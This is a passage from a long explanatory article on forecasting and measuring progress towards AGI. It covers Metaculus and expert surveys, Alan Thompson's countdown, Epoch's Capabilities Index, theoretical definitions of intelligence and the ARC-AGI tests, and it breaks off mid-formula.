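| Weakly general | Score 90% on puzzles about what a word such as "it" refers to | Probably |
| Weakly general | Reach the 75th percentile in the maths section of the SAT, a US university entrance exam, after training on fewer than ten past papers | The score, yes; the training limit, almost certainly not |
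| Weakly general | Explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play | Unclear |
| General | Pass the two-hour Turing test | Unclear |
| General | Average 90% on exam questions in 57 subjects, with at least 75% in each | The average, yes; every subject, less clear |
| General | Solve 90% of a set of job-interview programming problems at the first attempt | Probably |
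| General | Assemble a detailed model of a Ferrari from the printed instructions | Apparently not |

The exam questions were difficult for AI in 2020 and are now among the easiest items on the list. The model car is still a serious obstacle, because it needs a robot with good hands. Ege Erdil expects robots to fold laundry soon, but that task tolerates much more error than the model car does.

On 26 July 2026, the median forecast on Metaculus was August 2028 for the weakly general system, from about 1,800 forecasters, and October 2032 for the general one, from about 1,900. At the end of August 2025, the median in Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) had been April 2027. The median date for that system therefore became 16 months later over 11 months, even though AI was improving quickly.

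Some of this movement occurs because forecasters expected something soon and it didn't arrive. The details of the tests probably matter too. An AI company gains little by teaching its best model an Atari game from 1984, and it can't easily remove old exam papers from a training set that covers much of the internet. Forecasters have to predict both when a system could pass the tests and when someone will run them.

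The forecast date for the general system hardly changed between August 2025 and March 2026. Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) gave July 2032 in August 2025, and a copy kept by Longterm Wiki shows September 2032 in March 2026. Forecasters still disagreed a great deal, with the middle half of the combined August 2025 forecast running from November 2027 to December 2041.

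### The dates side by side

A newer and much smaller poll gives earlier dates. The news site Cybernews questioned 103 researchers between 1 and 9 October 2026, according to *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), an article on the Romanian technology site Playtech. Cybernews defined AGI as a system that does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks unlike those it was trained for. Of the respondents, 22.3% said AGI already exists, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% expected it in three to five years. The median respondent therefore expected it in three to five years.

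| Forecast | Milestone | Who answered | When | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, HLMI | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply | Published AI researchers | December 2024 | 2042 |
| AI Impacts, full automation | Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply | Published AI researchers | December 2024 | 2098 |
| LEAP experts | Beats the 90th-percentile professional in every non-physical occupation, at up to five times the cost | AI scientists, industry figures, economists, policy researchers | April–May 2026 | 2050, if before 2100 |
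| LEAP superforecasters | Same as above | People with strong forecasting records | April–May 2026 | 2047, if before 2100 |
| Metaculus, weakly general | Four tests, including an Atari game | About 1,800 volunteers | July 2026 | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, general | Four tests, including a model car | About 1,900 volunteers | July 2026 | October 2032 |
| Cybernews | A wide range of intellectual tasks, at the level of a well-trained person | 103 AI researchers | October 2026 | Three to five years away |

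### Harder milestones and older answers

HLMI includes physical work, while Shane Legg's minimal AGI and Greg Brockman's AGI don't. In the 2023 survey, researchers thought it would take 17 years, until 2040, before a machine had an even chance of being able to install the electrical wiring in a new home. HLMI can't arrive before a machine can do that. A researcher could therefore give 2042 for HLMI and still agree with Legg that minimal AGI will probably arrive before 2028.

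Metaculus has questions on both weakly general and general AI systems, so comparing their forecasts gives a rough measure of how many years a harder test adds. In July 2026 the forecast for the general system was four years later than the one for the weakly general system. That gap is far smaller than the gap between Metaculus and LEAP, but the general question still has only four tests, while LEAP's definition covers every desk job in the economy.

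The age of the answers matters most for the AI Impacts survey. Its respondents gave 2042 in December 2024, before any model from 2025 or 2026 was released. Their date moved 13 years earlier between the summer of 2022 and October 2023, and another five years earlier in the following 14 months. If it has kept moving at the slower of those rates, it would be about 2033 by the end of 2026. That is a guess, because the date moved by only one year between 2016 and 2022.

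The 13-year jump is odd because researchers' forecasts for 32 specific tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a hit song, came forward by an average of only one year in the same period. If they had learned that AI was progressing faster, you might expect the task forecasts to have moved more. The release of ChatGPT may have changed their general impression of AI without changing their minds much about any particular ability.

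LEAP's panel gave its late dates in the spring of 2026, so old data can't explain them. Its members hadn't seen GPT-6 Astra or METR's findings at Anthropic, but they knew about most of the progress that led company leaders to expect AGI soon.

### How much is wording?

An interviewer who wants a date from a company leader usually asks when AGI will arrive. That question is closer to the version of the 2023 survey that asked for years, where respondents put HLMI in 2040. The published figure is 2047 because it also includes respondents who gave probabilities. So the question format alone could account for about seven years of the difference between the survey and a typical interview.

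The 69-year gap is much larger, but it affects only people who quote the date for full automation. They should at least give the HLMI date next to it, as AI Impacts does. The two dates can't both be good estimates of when machines will be able to do everything people do, and the survey gives no reason to trust the later one more.

### Where forecasters really disagree

The clearest sign of a real disagreement about how fast AI will progress comes from a question that doesn't depend on the definition of AGI. LEAP asked when an AI model would reach an 80% time horizon of eight hours on METR's software tasks. The median expert answered 2030, and the median superforecaster answered 2028.

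When the survey opened, the longest such horizon was 1.5 hours. The experts expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, which means doubling about every seven months. Getting from 3.4 hours to eight takes 1.2 more doublings, or another five to nine months on METR's trend, but the experts' answers imply three or four years. They seem to have expected the trend to hold for the rest of the year and then slow sharply. The panel's record on earlier benchmark questions suggests that they were too cautious, though a forecaster who expected limits on computing power or training methods would give the same answer.

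In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, Scott Alexander gives a 50% chance of AGI by 2034, defining it as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. LEAP's definition is fairly close, but it requires every non-physical occupation, top-tenth performance and a limited cost, so its date should be later. Its experts' unconditional median is about 23 years later than Alexander's. For the definitions alone to explain that gap, the last tenth of jobs and LEAP's other conditions would have to take longer than all the progress Alexander expects between now and 2034.

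Alexander's main reason to expect AGI even sooner is that AI could speed up its own development, but researchers disagree about this. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers from universities and leading AI companies in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). The academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than the company researchers. A survey with too few company researchers could therefore give later dates.

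Forecasts also vary with where respondents studied. In Grace and colleagues' preprint, those who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than other respondents.

A median hides most of the uncertainty and disagreement in experts' forecasts. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that about half of the variation in the LEAP experts' early forecasts came from each expert's own uncertainty and half from differences between experts. In a 2025 survey described by Sarma and colleagues, a quarter of experts put the chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems by 2040 at 81%, and another quarter put it at 30%. Researchers may not realise how much they disagree. When AI Impacts asked them in 2023 how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about the date of HLMI, only 10% said "a lot".

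Researchers also disagree about whether current methods can produce AGI. In the Cybernews poll, 52.4% of researchers thought AGI would take a fundamental breakthrough, 26.2% thought current methods might be enough and 19.4% thought they were.

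## How do trackers such as Alan Thompson's countdown score progress?

Surveys and forecasting panels estimate the year AGI will arrive. Some websites instead estimate how far AI has already come towards AGI, and raise the figure as news arrives. *Alan's conservative countdown to AGI* (Thompson, 2020–2026), kept by the Australian AI consultant Alan D. Thompson, put the figure at 99% on 11 November 2026.

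Anyone who sees the number on Alan Thompson's countdown will probably conclude that AGI is almost here. Whether the number supports that conclusion depends on what Thompson counts and how he converts it into points.

### Thompson's standard

Thompson has a degree in computer science with psychology, and spent a decade working on human intelligence. He was chairman of gifted families at Mensa, the high-IQ society. He returned to AI when GPT-3 came out in 2020, and now publishes a newsletter and a large table of language models. He lists Microsoft, RAND and the European Commission among his readers. He sells advice and talks on AI, so he benefits from attention much as the company leaders do.

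Thompson defines AGI as a machine that performs at the level of the average (median) human. His example is a 30-year-old woman in India who works as a product manager, or perhaps in agriculture or medicine. She speaks two languages, will read 700 books in her life, has an IQ of about 100 and would score about 1050 out of 1600 on the SAT. She can make coffee in a strange kitchen and assemble IKEA furniture, but she can't build a house. The SAT score is an odd choice, because 1050 is the median among people who take the test, and most people in the world never do. Thompson's standard is still far lower than Demis Hassabis's Einstein test.

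Thompson includes the coffee and furniture tests because he thinks AGI needs a body. A reader objected that Stephen Hawking was no less intelligent after he lost the ability to move. Thompson replied that intelligence may include dealing with new physical situations, that Hawking had a working body for more than two decades, and that the main IQ tests for children have them handle blocks and other objects. The point about Hawking suggests that a body helps a mind develop, but not that a developed mind still needs one. Still, a machine that matches the median adult has to be able to make coffee, however intelligence is defined.

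Below the definitions, Thompson keeps a log of dated events with links, newest first. Each entry has either a percentage or the label "INFO", which marks events that don't affect the countdown. The INFO entries include a humanoid robot's half-marathon, a perfect score by OpenAI's o1 in a university maths exam, and several declarations that AGI has arrived. Many of the other entries repeat the previous percentage. From February to June 2026, for example, Thompson logged four advances in robotics without moving the countdown from 97%.

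### From 20% to 99%

Thompson gives 10% for the foundational work of people such as Alan Turing, and 20% for the Transformer, the 2017 network design behind most language models.

| Period | Countdown | Length | Average time per point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer (August 2017) to GPT-3 (November 2020) | 20% to 30% | 39 months | 3.9 months |
| GPT-3 to GPT-4 (March 2023) | 30% to 48% | 28 months | 1.6 months |
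| GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 48% to 75% | 15 months | 0.6 months |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet to an update of 1X's home robot NEO (April 2025) | 75% to 94% | 10 months | 0.5 months |
| NEO update to September 2026 | 94% to 99% | 17 months | 3.4 months |

The countdown gained 27 points in the 15 months after GPT-4, but only five in the 17 months after April 2025. Taken literally, this means progress towards AGI slowed to about a sixth of its earlier pace. METR's time horizons showed no such slowdown over the same period.

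Thompson explains part of the difference by saying that language models had passed the average person on most written tests by 2025, so he stopped giving points for those tests. When xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, he left the countdown at 94% until he saw "further average human-like capabilities", for example in a robot. He gave no points when AI systems from OpenAI and Google reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad the same month, or for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. In his view, the abilities still missing by then were skilled physical work, learning after training, and senses such as touch.

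The slowdown may therefore reflect real difficulties in robotics and continual learning. But progress on a scale that ends at 100% also has to slow down if its author awards most of the points early. At the pace of 2023 and early 2024, the countdown would have covered its last six points and reached 100% by the summer of 2025, when robots still could not assemble a bookcase. To avoid declaring AGI before he thought it existed, Thompson had to award fewer points for each later advance.

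### How much is an event worth?

Thompson doesn't publish a formula or a set of weights. The changes between entries show what he gave for each event.

| Event | Points |
|---|---|
| Gato, a DeepMind model that chats, plays Atari games and stacks blocks with a robot arm (May 2022) | 8 |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 6 |
| Google's Gemini Ultra scores 90% on MMLU, a large set of exam questions (December 2023) | 5 |
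| The humanoid robot Figure 01 makes coffee after watching people do it (January 2024) | 0 |
| OpenAI's reasoning model o1 (September 2024) | 5 |
| Google DeepMind's Nested Learning, a design for models that keep learning in use (November 2025) | 1 |
| Google and Boston Dynamics plan to put Gemini models into Atlas robots (January 2026) | 1 |
| Gemini Robotics 2 controls a whole humanoid body (July 2026) | 1 |

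Thompson's percentage gives some abilities more weight than others. His table lists 15 things the median human can do, including remembering about seven items, smelling a fragrance and assembling furniture. If each counted equally, a machine that lacked only furniture assembly would score 93%. For that machine to score 99%, furniture assembly has to be worth much less than the average item, and Thompson doesn't explain why it should be.

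The points for Gemini Ultra are hard to reconcile with a median standard. Thompson's entry puts average people at 34.5% on MMLU and experts at 89.8%. GPT-4 had already scored 86.4%, so it had passed the average person long before Gemini Ultra reached 90%. Thompson also gave points for new mathematical discoveries, olympiad problems, PhD-level science questions and a machine-written paper that passed peer review. Between December 2023 and March 2025, about 20 points came mainly from things like these, which the woman in his example couldn't do. He classes expert performance as superintelligence, not AGI.

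One possible explanation is that Thompson has two definitions. Besides the median-human definition, he gives a "slightly stricter" version, in which the machine must understand the world at least as well as "any human, in practically every field" and be able to act in it physically. Taken literally, this is much stricter, because the machine would have to match the best surgeon, translator and tax lawyer alive. That definition would justify giving points for expert feats, but not a score of 99%. Thompson may only mean any ordinary human, in which case the two definitions agree and the expert feats shouldn't have counted.

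Some of the smaller decisions are also difficult to reconstruct. In January 2026, Thompson raised the countdown to 97% for something Google and Boston Dynamics aimed to do, but he left it there when other groups showed robots cooking a meal and handling eggs. He gave a point for Nested Learning because he saw it as a major shift away from models that stop learning after training. In April 2026, he gave nothing for a method from ByteDance and Peking University with a similar purpose, which he called a stepping stone. He also gave nothing for a coding model that its developer, Cursor, was already updating from users' reactions as often as every five hours. He may have good reasons for treating them differently, but nobody else could have predicted the scores.

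Thompson described his milestones as "consistent, justified" in October 2025, when he rejected a lower, test-based AGI score. His justifications can be specific. In July 2026, he kept the furniture test open because Gemini Robotics 2 screwed in a light bulb only 36% of the time, which is worse than the median person would do. Readers can check that figure through his link, but they can't check why he gave the whole system one point and GPT-4 six. Two careful people using the same log could easily end up twenty points apart.

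The log's past entries also change. A March 2025 copy of *Alan’s conservative countdown to AGI* includes an INFO entry, since removed, about a rumoured OpenAI breakthrough. It lacks the entry for a smell sensor that now appears under December 2024. Neither edit changed a percentage, but archived copies are a better record of how Thompson's judgment developed than the current page.

### The milestones he set in advance

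A countdown is easier to test if its author commits to milestones before machines reach them. Thompson did this for three levels. Around 50%, models would be helpful, honest and harmless, with an emphasis on truthfulness. Around 60%, a language model would control a body that could move and handle things on its own. Around 80%, a machine would pass Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak's coffee test, which requires it to enter an unfamiliar house, find what it needs and make a cup of coffee.

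Thompson raised the countdown to 50% in June 2023 for a Harvard method of steering models towards truthful answers. Models continued to make things up, and he did not credit truthfulness itself until the countdown was close to 99%. When GPT-4 came out, he had written that the countdown needed physical embodiment to reach 60%. By December 2023 he had logged a few robots connected to language models, but he raised the countdown from 56% to 61% for Gemini Ultra's exam result and its ability to handle images, audio and video.

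In September 2024, Thompson linked to videos of the robot NEO walking into an unfamiliar house and making filter coffee, the task in the coffee test. He filed this under INFO, with a question mark after the part about finding the tools, which was sensible because a video of one success doesn't show how often the robot fails. But in the same month he moved the countdown from 76% to 81% for o1, a model with no body. He didn't credit the coffee test until the countdown was near 99%.

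Thompson said "around" for each level, and nobody could have known in what order the abilities would arrive, so being off by a few points would be fair. But truthfulness arrived almost fifty points late and the coffee test almost twenty. A reader who saw 88% in early 2025 and looked up what it meant would have credited AI with two abilities that Thompson thought it lacked.

The condition for 100% has also changed. In February 2025, with the countdown at 88%, Thompson wrote that it would reach 100% as soon as multimodal models and humanoid robots were combined in practice. Gemini Robotics 2 looks a lot like that combination, but he raised the countdown only to 98% for it. The last point now depends on multi-step furniture assembly. Thompson's records of this task are inconsistent, since he ticks IKEA assembly for 2026 in his table of human abilities but lists it as unfinished in the log.

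### One machine or many?

Thompson's definition refers to "a machine", but he adds up what different machines have done and states that "no single platform is required." A chatbot passes the exams, a robot from another company makes the coffee, and a sensor from a third identifies smells.

Counting abilities from separate systems is reasonable if the question is whether people have invented all the parts. It's also convenient for a tracker, since companies rarely build one product that does everything and waiting for one could hide a lot of progress. But the parts may be difficult to combine. The robot that makes coffee might run a small model that couldn't pass the exams, and the large model that passes them might respond too slowly to catch a falling cup. Burnell and colleagues would count all the modules inside a product as one system, but here no product contains all the parts.

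The rule doesn't require any one system to have all the abilities on the list. A village may similarly have a surgeon, a carpenter and a Japanese speaker without any one person being all three. The 99% may be roughly right if AGI only requires each ability to exist somewhere. But if AGI requires one system that an employer could send to a new job each week, nobody has measured how close such a system is, and it could still be some way off when the last item on the list is done.

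### Dates that readers fitted to the series

Thompson also displays several attempts by readers to extend his percentages to 100%. They all date from 2023.

| Fitted in | Method | Predicted date for 100% | Countdown at that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | A reader asked GPT-4 | 18 July 2025 | 94% |
| July 2023 | Polynomial regression (fitting a smooth curve) | October 2026 | 99% |
| October 2023 | A reader's chart | July 2026 | 98% |
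| December 2023 | GPT-4 again | 26 January 2025 | 88% |

All four dates have passed. The most recent fit was the least accurate, although it had the most data. By December 2023 the countdown had gained 16 points in nine months, and GPT-4 apparently extrapolated that pace. The July 2023 fit, which Thompson's page calls the more conservative version, was accurate to within a point.

These were readers' calculations, and Thompson never said he endorsed them, so they don't count against him as a forecaster. They do show how the percentages behave when somebody treats them as measurements. METR's trend can fail because AI development slows or because the tasks are unrepresentative. A curve through Thompson's series can also fail because he becomes stricter, and even a perfect fit would only have predicted the day he would write "100%".

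### A checklist and a dashboard

Thompson (2024), in *Alan's ASI checklist (first 50)*, also lists fifty milestones for artificial superintelligence, so each could count for two percentage points. They include the first major new mathematical proof, an AI-run company worth $1 billion and a million autonomous humanoid robots in people's homes. None had been checked off in early 2025. Thompson now updates this list more often than the AGI countdown because AI keeps making discoveries that ordinary people couldn't. AI is therefore reaching superhuman milestones before it has completed the median-human ones.

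A reader can disagree about one item on a checklist like this and recalculate the total, but that doesn't make the total meaningful. Resolving a mathematical conjecture counts as much as achieving faster-than-light travel. Known physics rules out faster-than-light travel, so the list might never be finished, however capable AI becomes. Other items, such as environmental issues being "resolved", are too vague to tick with confidence. Thompson says that the list is not exhaustive and that the order may change, which is fine for a list of things to watch for, but a score of 40% wouldn't mean that AI is two-fifths of the way to superintelligence.

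Other trackers average forecasts instead of trying to measure progress. Goodheart Labs runs a dashboard that combines forecasts from Metaculus, Manifold and Kalshi, another prediction market. In May 2026, its median forecast for AGI was 2031, with an 80% range from 2027 to 2043. The forecast is given in years, a unit everyone understands, and the range shows how uncertain the forecasters are.

Such a dashboard may combine forecasts of different events. For example, the midpoint of Metaculus's July 2026 medians for its weakly general and general systems is September 2030, but that date is not the median for either system and doesn't correspond to any definition of AGI. Averaging helps when everyone answers the same question, but here the test for the weakly general system includes playing an Atari game, while the test for the general system includes assembling a model car. The forecasts also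 aren't fully independent, because the same people can use several sites and read the same news.

### How Epoch's Capabilities Index works

The Epoch Capabilities Index is built very differently. It currently puts 41 benchmarks on one scale. Epoch AI's *Overview* explains that comparing models over several years requires many benchmarks, because any one benchmark stops being useful when the best models all score close to 100%. METR used Anthropic's version of the index to estimate how much faster Anthropic's models were improving.

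The method comes from educational testing, where examiners have to compare students who sat different papers. A score of 60% on a hard paper may be better than 80% on an easy one, but you can't tell which paper was harder without knowing how good the students were. Epoch estimates both together. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, each model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α. The expected score is

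score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. The benchmark's slope determines how fast the score changes as capability rises above or falls below that level. Epoch gives the example of two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes.

| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score of a model at 140 | 39% | 25% |
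| Expected score of a model at 150 | 59% | 72% |
| Points needed to go from 20% to 80% | About 35 | About 13 |

ARC-AGI separates models well only when their ability is close to its difficulty. WeirdML separates them less sharply, but over a much wider range of ability.

Epoch can compare models that have never taken the same test by linking them through other models. Suppose every benchmark has a slope of 0.1. On the first benchmark, model A scores 50% and model B scores 73%, so the formula puts B ten points above A. On a second, harder benchmark, B scores 50% and model C scores 73%, so C is ten points above B and twenty above A. Real scores are noisy and never fit together this neatly, so Epoch looks for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best explain all the scores at once, and gives a 90% range for each model.

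The expected scores depend only on the differences between capabilities (C) and difficulties (D), so adding ten to every capability and every difficulty would change nothing. The data don't determine the size of a point either. Epoch AI sets both the zero point and the size of a point by placing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, which makes one point a twentieth of the gap between those two models. Epoch could just as well have placed them at 0 and 100. A model now at 160 would then be at 150, but that wouldn't mean it was 150% of the way to any goal.

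Epoch doesn't use release dates, computing power or developer names to calculate its scores, so it can't build in a trend by assuming that newer models are better. It also leaves out any model with fewer than four benchmark scores between 10% and 90%, since scores near the extremes are a poor measure of how good a model is. Thompson has no such rule, and a single robot video or press release can be enough for a point on his countdown.

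Epoch assumes that scores on every benchmark follow the same S-shaped curve, only shifted or stretched. Other shapes might fit the scores about as well and would mostly keep the models in the same order, but they would give different gaps between them. Epoch's ranking of models is therefore more reliable than its estimates of how far apart they are.

The choice of benchmarks also affects the index, and abilities that no benchmark tests, such as making coffee, don't count towards it. People write new benchmarks to test what current models are just starting to do, which recently has often meant mathematics, programming and long chains of reasoning. If models improve fastest in those areas, an index made up mostly of such tests will rise faster than one that gives equal weight to tasks such as looking after a patient.

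*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, proposes using the method to detect sudden accelerations in AI progress. Epoch AI notes that the paper tested a simple case in which progress speeds up at a single moment, while a real acceleration might be gradual. Epoch AI also calls the work "just an early attempt" at combining benchmarks.

The index has no point marked AGI. Researchers could give the benchmarks to people and place their results on the same scale, but a person's position would depend heavily on which tests they took, because some tasks that are trivial for people are still hard for models. Epoch AI acknowledges that a value on its own is "an abstract number", and publishes curves that convert it into expected scores on particular benchmarks. Based on the two slopes above, a model should reach 90% on ARC-AGI at about 156 points and on WeirdML at about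 173.

### Why 99% doesn't mean soon

A marathon runner who has covered 99% of the distance has 422 metres left, and at an ordinary pace she'll finish in two or three minutes. We can estimate her remaining time because every kilometre is the same length and we know her speed.

The Epoch index supports a modest version of the same calculation. If the best model were at 158 and such models were gaining 15 points a year, it would take about a year for one to reach 173 and score 90% on WeirdML. The forecast could easily be wrong, but anyone can check its unit, rate and endpoint. It can't be used to predict when AGI will arrive unless somebody can show that AGI requires a particular score.

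Thompson's points have no fixed size, and have taken an average of half a month to almost four months each, depending on the period. At those rates, the last point would come between two weeks and four months after September 2026, but the lower end of that range had already passed when he updated the page in November. There's no reason to trust the upper end either. The 99%, like Greg Brockman's "70 to 80% there", doesn't give a probability or a date.

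Furniture assembly shows how much work one point of the countdown could represent. In the tests from July 2026 that Thompson cites, Gemini Robotics 2 succeeded at precise insertion 89.6% of the time, using a pair of robot arms. If a bookcase needed 20 insertions of similar difficulty and one failure ruined it, the robot would finish about 11% of its bookcases. To finish 90%, it would have to succeed at 99.5% of insertions, cutting its failure rate to about a twentieth. A robot that notices its mistakes and tries again could finish as many with a lower success rate per attempt, and Google DeepMind says that its newest system does correct itself when a step fails. Screwing in parts would probably make the job harder, since the success rate for screwing in a light bulb was 36%.

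Engineers might solve this in months or years, and the countdown would stay at 99% the whole time. It could also reach 100% next week if a company releases a video of a robot building a wardrobe and Thompson decides that a single demonstration is enough.

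## Is intelligence what a system can do or how well it learns?

Thompson's countdown and the Epoch Capabilities Index both measure what AI systems can already do. A system that learned a skill in an afternoon scores the same as one that needed a million practice examples. The two leading theoretical definitions of intelligence differ on whether learning efficiency matters. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter define intelligence by how well an agent does across all possible environments, while François Chollet defines it by how efficiently a system learns.

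### Universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter set out their definition in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They wanted it to cover human intelligence but also to apply to machines that are nothing like people. An agent is anything that takes actions, and an environment is anything that answers those actions with observations and rewards, such as a game, a maze or a job. An agent's universal intelligence is

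Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent and μ is an environment. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to earn in that environment, which is at most 1. K(μ) is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that could simulate it. Σ means adding up the results for every environment a computer could simulate. There are infinitely many of these, so the factor 2^(−K(μ)) keeps the total finite by halving an environment's weight for every extra bit of complexity.

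Suppose there are only three environments. In each of them the agent keeps choosing between a left and a right button, and only one button pays at a time. One agent always presses left. The other makes some mistakes at first and then works out the pattern. (Real programs would be much longer than these.)

| Which button pays | Shortest program | Weight | Reward for "always left" | Reward for the learner |
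|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always left | 2 bits | 1/4 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Left and right in turn | 3 bits | 1/8 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Left, left, right, repeated | 5 bits | 1/32 | 0.67 | 0.7 |

The weighted sum of the rewards is 0.33 for the agent that always presses left and 0.35 for the learner. The learner scores only slightly higher because the simplest environment has most of the weight and needs no learning.

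The result also depends on the programming language. Program lengths are measured on a "reference machine", an idealised computer with its own language, and many machines would qualify. On another machine the same three programs might take 1, 4 and 5 bits. The agent that always presses left would then score 0.55 and the learner 0.52, so the less flexible agent would count as more intelligent. The lengths on any two such machines can differ only up to a limit, but that limit can be large, and a difference of 20 bits changes a weight by a factor of about a million.

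No computer can calculate the measure exactly. To show that a 500-bit program is the shortest for some environment, you would have to rule out every shorter program. Some of those run for a very long time without producing anything, and no general method can determine whether they ever will. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, call the measure "only asymptotically computable", meaning that a computer can keep improving its estimate, but there is no general way to determine how close the estimate is.

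A practical test of this kind would put a system through many unfamiliar environments and add up its rewards, without considering how it became good at them. Legg and Veness built a prototype and used it to compare several artificial agents. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) describes a related test by José Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe, which generates interactive environments automatically and allows for agents of very different speeds and abilities.

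Even an exact calculation might measure the wrong thing. Legg and Hutter justify giving simpler environments more weight by appealing to Occam's razor, the rule that you should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses the wide range of environments but rejects this justification. Occam's razor is a rule about what to believe, and it doesn't imply that success in simple environments matters more. A hospital ward would take an enormously long program to simulate, so an agent's performance there would add almost nothing to its score. Legg's own forecasts are about minimal AGI, a testable standard that he defines by comparison with people.

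### Chollet's reply

Chollet objects to measuring intelligence by skill because developers can raise a system's skill with training data, and the same objection applies to universal intelligence. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he adds that developers can build in knowledge from the start. A chess program built on its programmers' strategies plays well, but most of the intelligence involved was theirs. He therefore defines a system's intelligence as how efficiently it acquires skills over a range of tasks, given its priors (what it knew at the start), its experience and the difficulty of generalising to those tasks.

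Chollet's full formula averages over many tasks. For a single task it comes to roughly

intelligence = skill × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

Suppose two programs learn an unfamiliar card game until each wins 80% of its matches. Both start with 20 bits of relevant knowledge, but the first needs another 80 bits of information from practice and the second needs 380. A test of skill gives them the same score, but by Chollet's measure the first is four times as intelligent, because it reached that skill with 100 bits rather than 400. If the first program's designer had built in another 300 bits about card games, the two would be equally intelligent by this measure, although anyone who counted only practice matches would still think the first was the faster learner.

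The bottom of that fraction is hard to fill in. Nobody knows how many bits of useful knowledge a baby inherits from evolution. *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (2022) points out that a comparison between two agents has to weigh their built-in structure against their experience, and that the formula leaves open which priors are relevant. The amounts of information also come from the same branch of mathematics as Legg and Hutter's complexity, so nobody can calculate them exactly either. Chollet deals with this in practice by limiting the comparison to human-like intelligence and writing tests that need only "Core Knowledge", the basic grasp of objects, geometry and purposeful behaviour that people have from early childhood.

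*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), written as a dialogue, doubts that everything people mean by intelligence comes down to efficient learning, though it accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence. An elderly judge may be slow to learn a new computer system and still reason better than her clerks. The choice of definition matters in practice for AGI. If a system arrives already trained for almost any job but lacks continual learning, it could count as highly intelligent by its results, but that lack would count heavily against it on Chollet's definition.

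### The first two ARC tests

Chollet published the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1, along with his definition. Each task has a few pairs of small coloured grids, and the same hidden rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second. For example, shapes might fall to the bottom, or everything but the largest shape might disappear. The test-taker then has to apply the rule to a new grid. The rule changes with every task, so memorising answers doesn't help, and there are too few examples for ordinary statistical learning.

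People find this easy. A task takes them about 30 seconds on average, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper from the ARC Prize Foundation, which now runs the tests. AI systems did poorly at it for years. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) reports that the winner of the first competition, in 2020, scored 20%. By early 2024 developers had scaled up language models more than 10,000-fold, but the best score was only about 34%. The best competition score reached 55.5% later that year, and OpenAI's o1 and o3, which reason at length before answering, then did much better than earlier language models. This supported Chollet's view that larger models alone wouldn't be enough, though overcoming the obstacle took only one new technique.

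ARC Prize (2025), the foundation Chollet started with Mike Knoop, released ARC-AGI-2 that March. Its tasks use the same grids but combine several rules or include symbols whose meaning the test-taker has to work out. For example, a key in one corner might show which colour to give each kind of shape. The foundation tried the tasks on more than 400 people and kept only those that at least two people had solved within two attempts. A task takes a person about five minutes.

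At launch, ordinary language models scored 0% and reasoning models in single digits. By December 2025, ARC Prize had verified 37.6% for Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and 54% for a system from Poetiq that repeatedly refined its answers using Google's Gemini 3 Pro, at $30 a task. In July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reached 92.5%.

High scores on these tests don't necessarily show the efficient learning that Chollet wanted to measure. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a model trained only on ARC data, with 75 million parameters, a tiny fraction of the size of a leading language model. It solved about 76% of the public evaluation tasks in ARC-AGI-1, with roughly four hours of training and testing on one chip. GPT-5 scored 65.7% on the same benchmark in 2025, though on different tasks, according to The Decoder's *Grok 4 edges out GPT-5 in complex reasoning benchmark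 ARC-AGI*. Cognizant's model can't hold a conversation or write a program, and it scored only about 17% on ARC-AGI-2.

The foundation thinks something similar happened with the largest models. Its *ARC-AGI-3* paper describes how a developer could have a model invent new puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the successful reasoning, over millions of puzzles. Keeping test questions private doesn't prevent this if they resemble the public ones closely enough. As evidence, the paper cites a Gemini 3 answer that used the puzzles' standard colour code, in which 3 means green, although the prompt gave only numbers and never mentioned ARC. The answer shows that the model had seen plenty of ARC material, but not that anyone trained it on millions of puzzles or that most of its score came from such training.

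### Games without instructions

For ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, the foundation replaced the puzzles with 135 small video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody explains the rules, the controls or even the goal. One game is a maze with guards and patrols, and the player has to find out by experimenting that the patrols move and how to deal with them. Each game has several levels, starting with an easy one. The foundation published 25 games as a demonstration. It kept the rest private and gave them different mechanics so that practising on the public games would be less useful.

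Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation accepted a game only if at least two of them finished every level on their first attempt. So "humans solve 100%" means some people can finish each game, not that a typical person can finish all of them.

The score depends on actions as well as success. For each level,

level score = (human actions / AI actions)²

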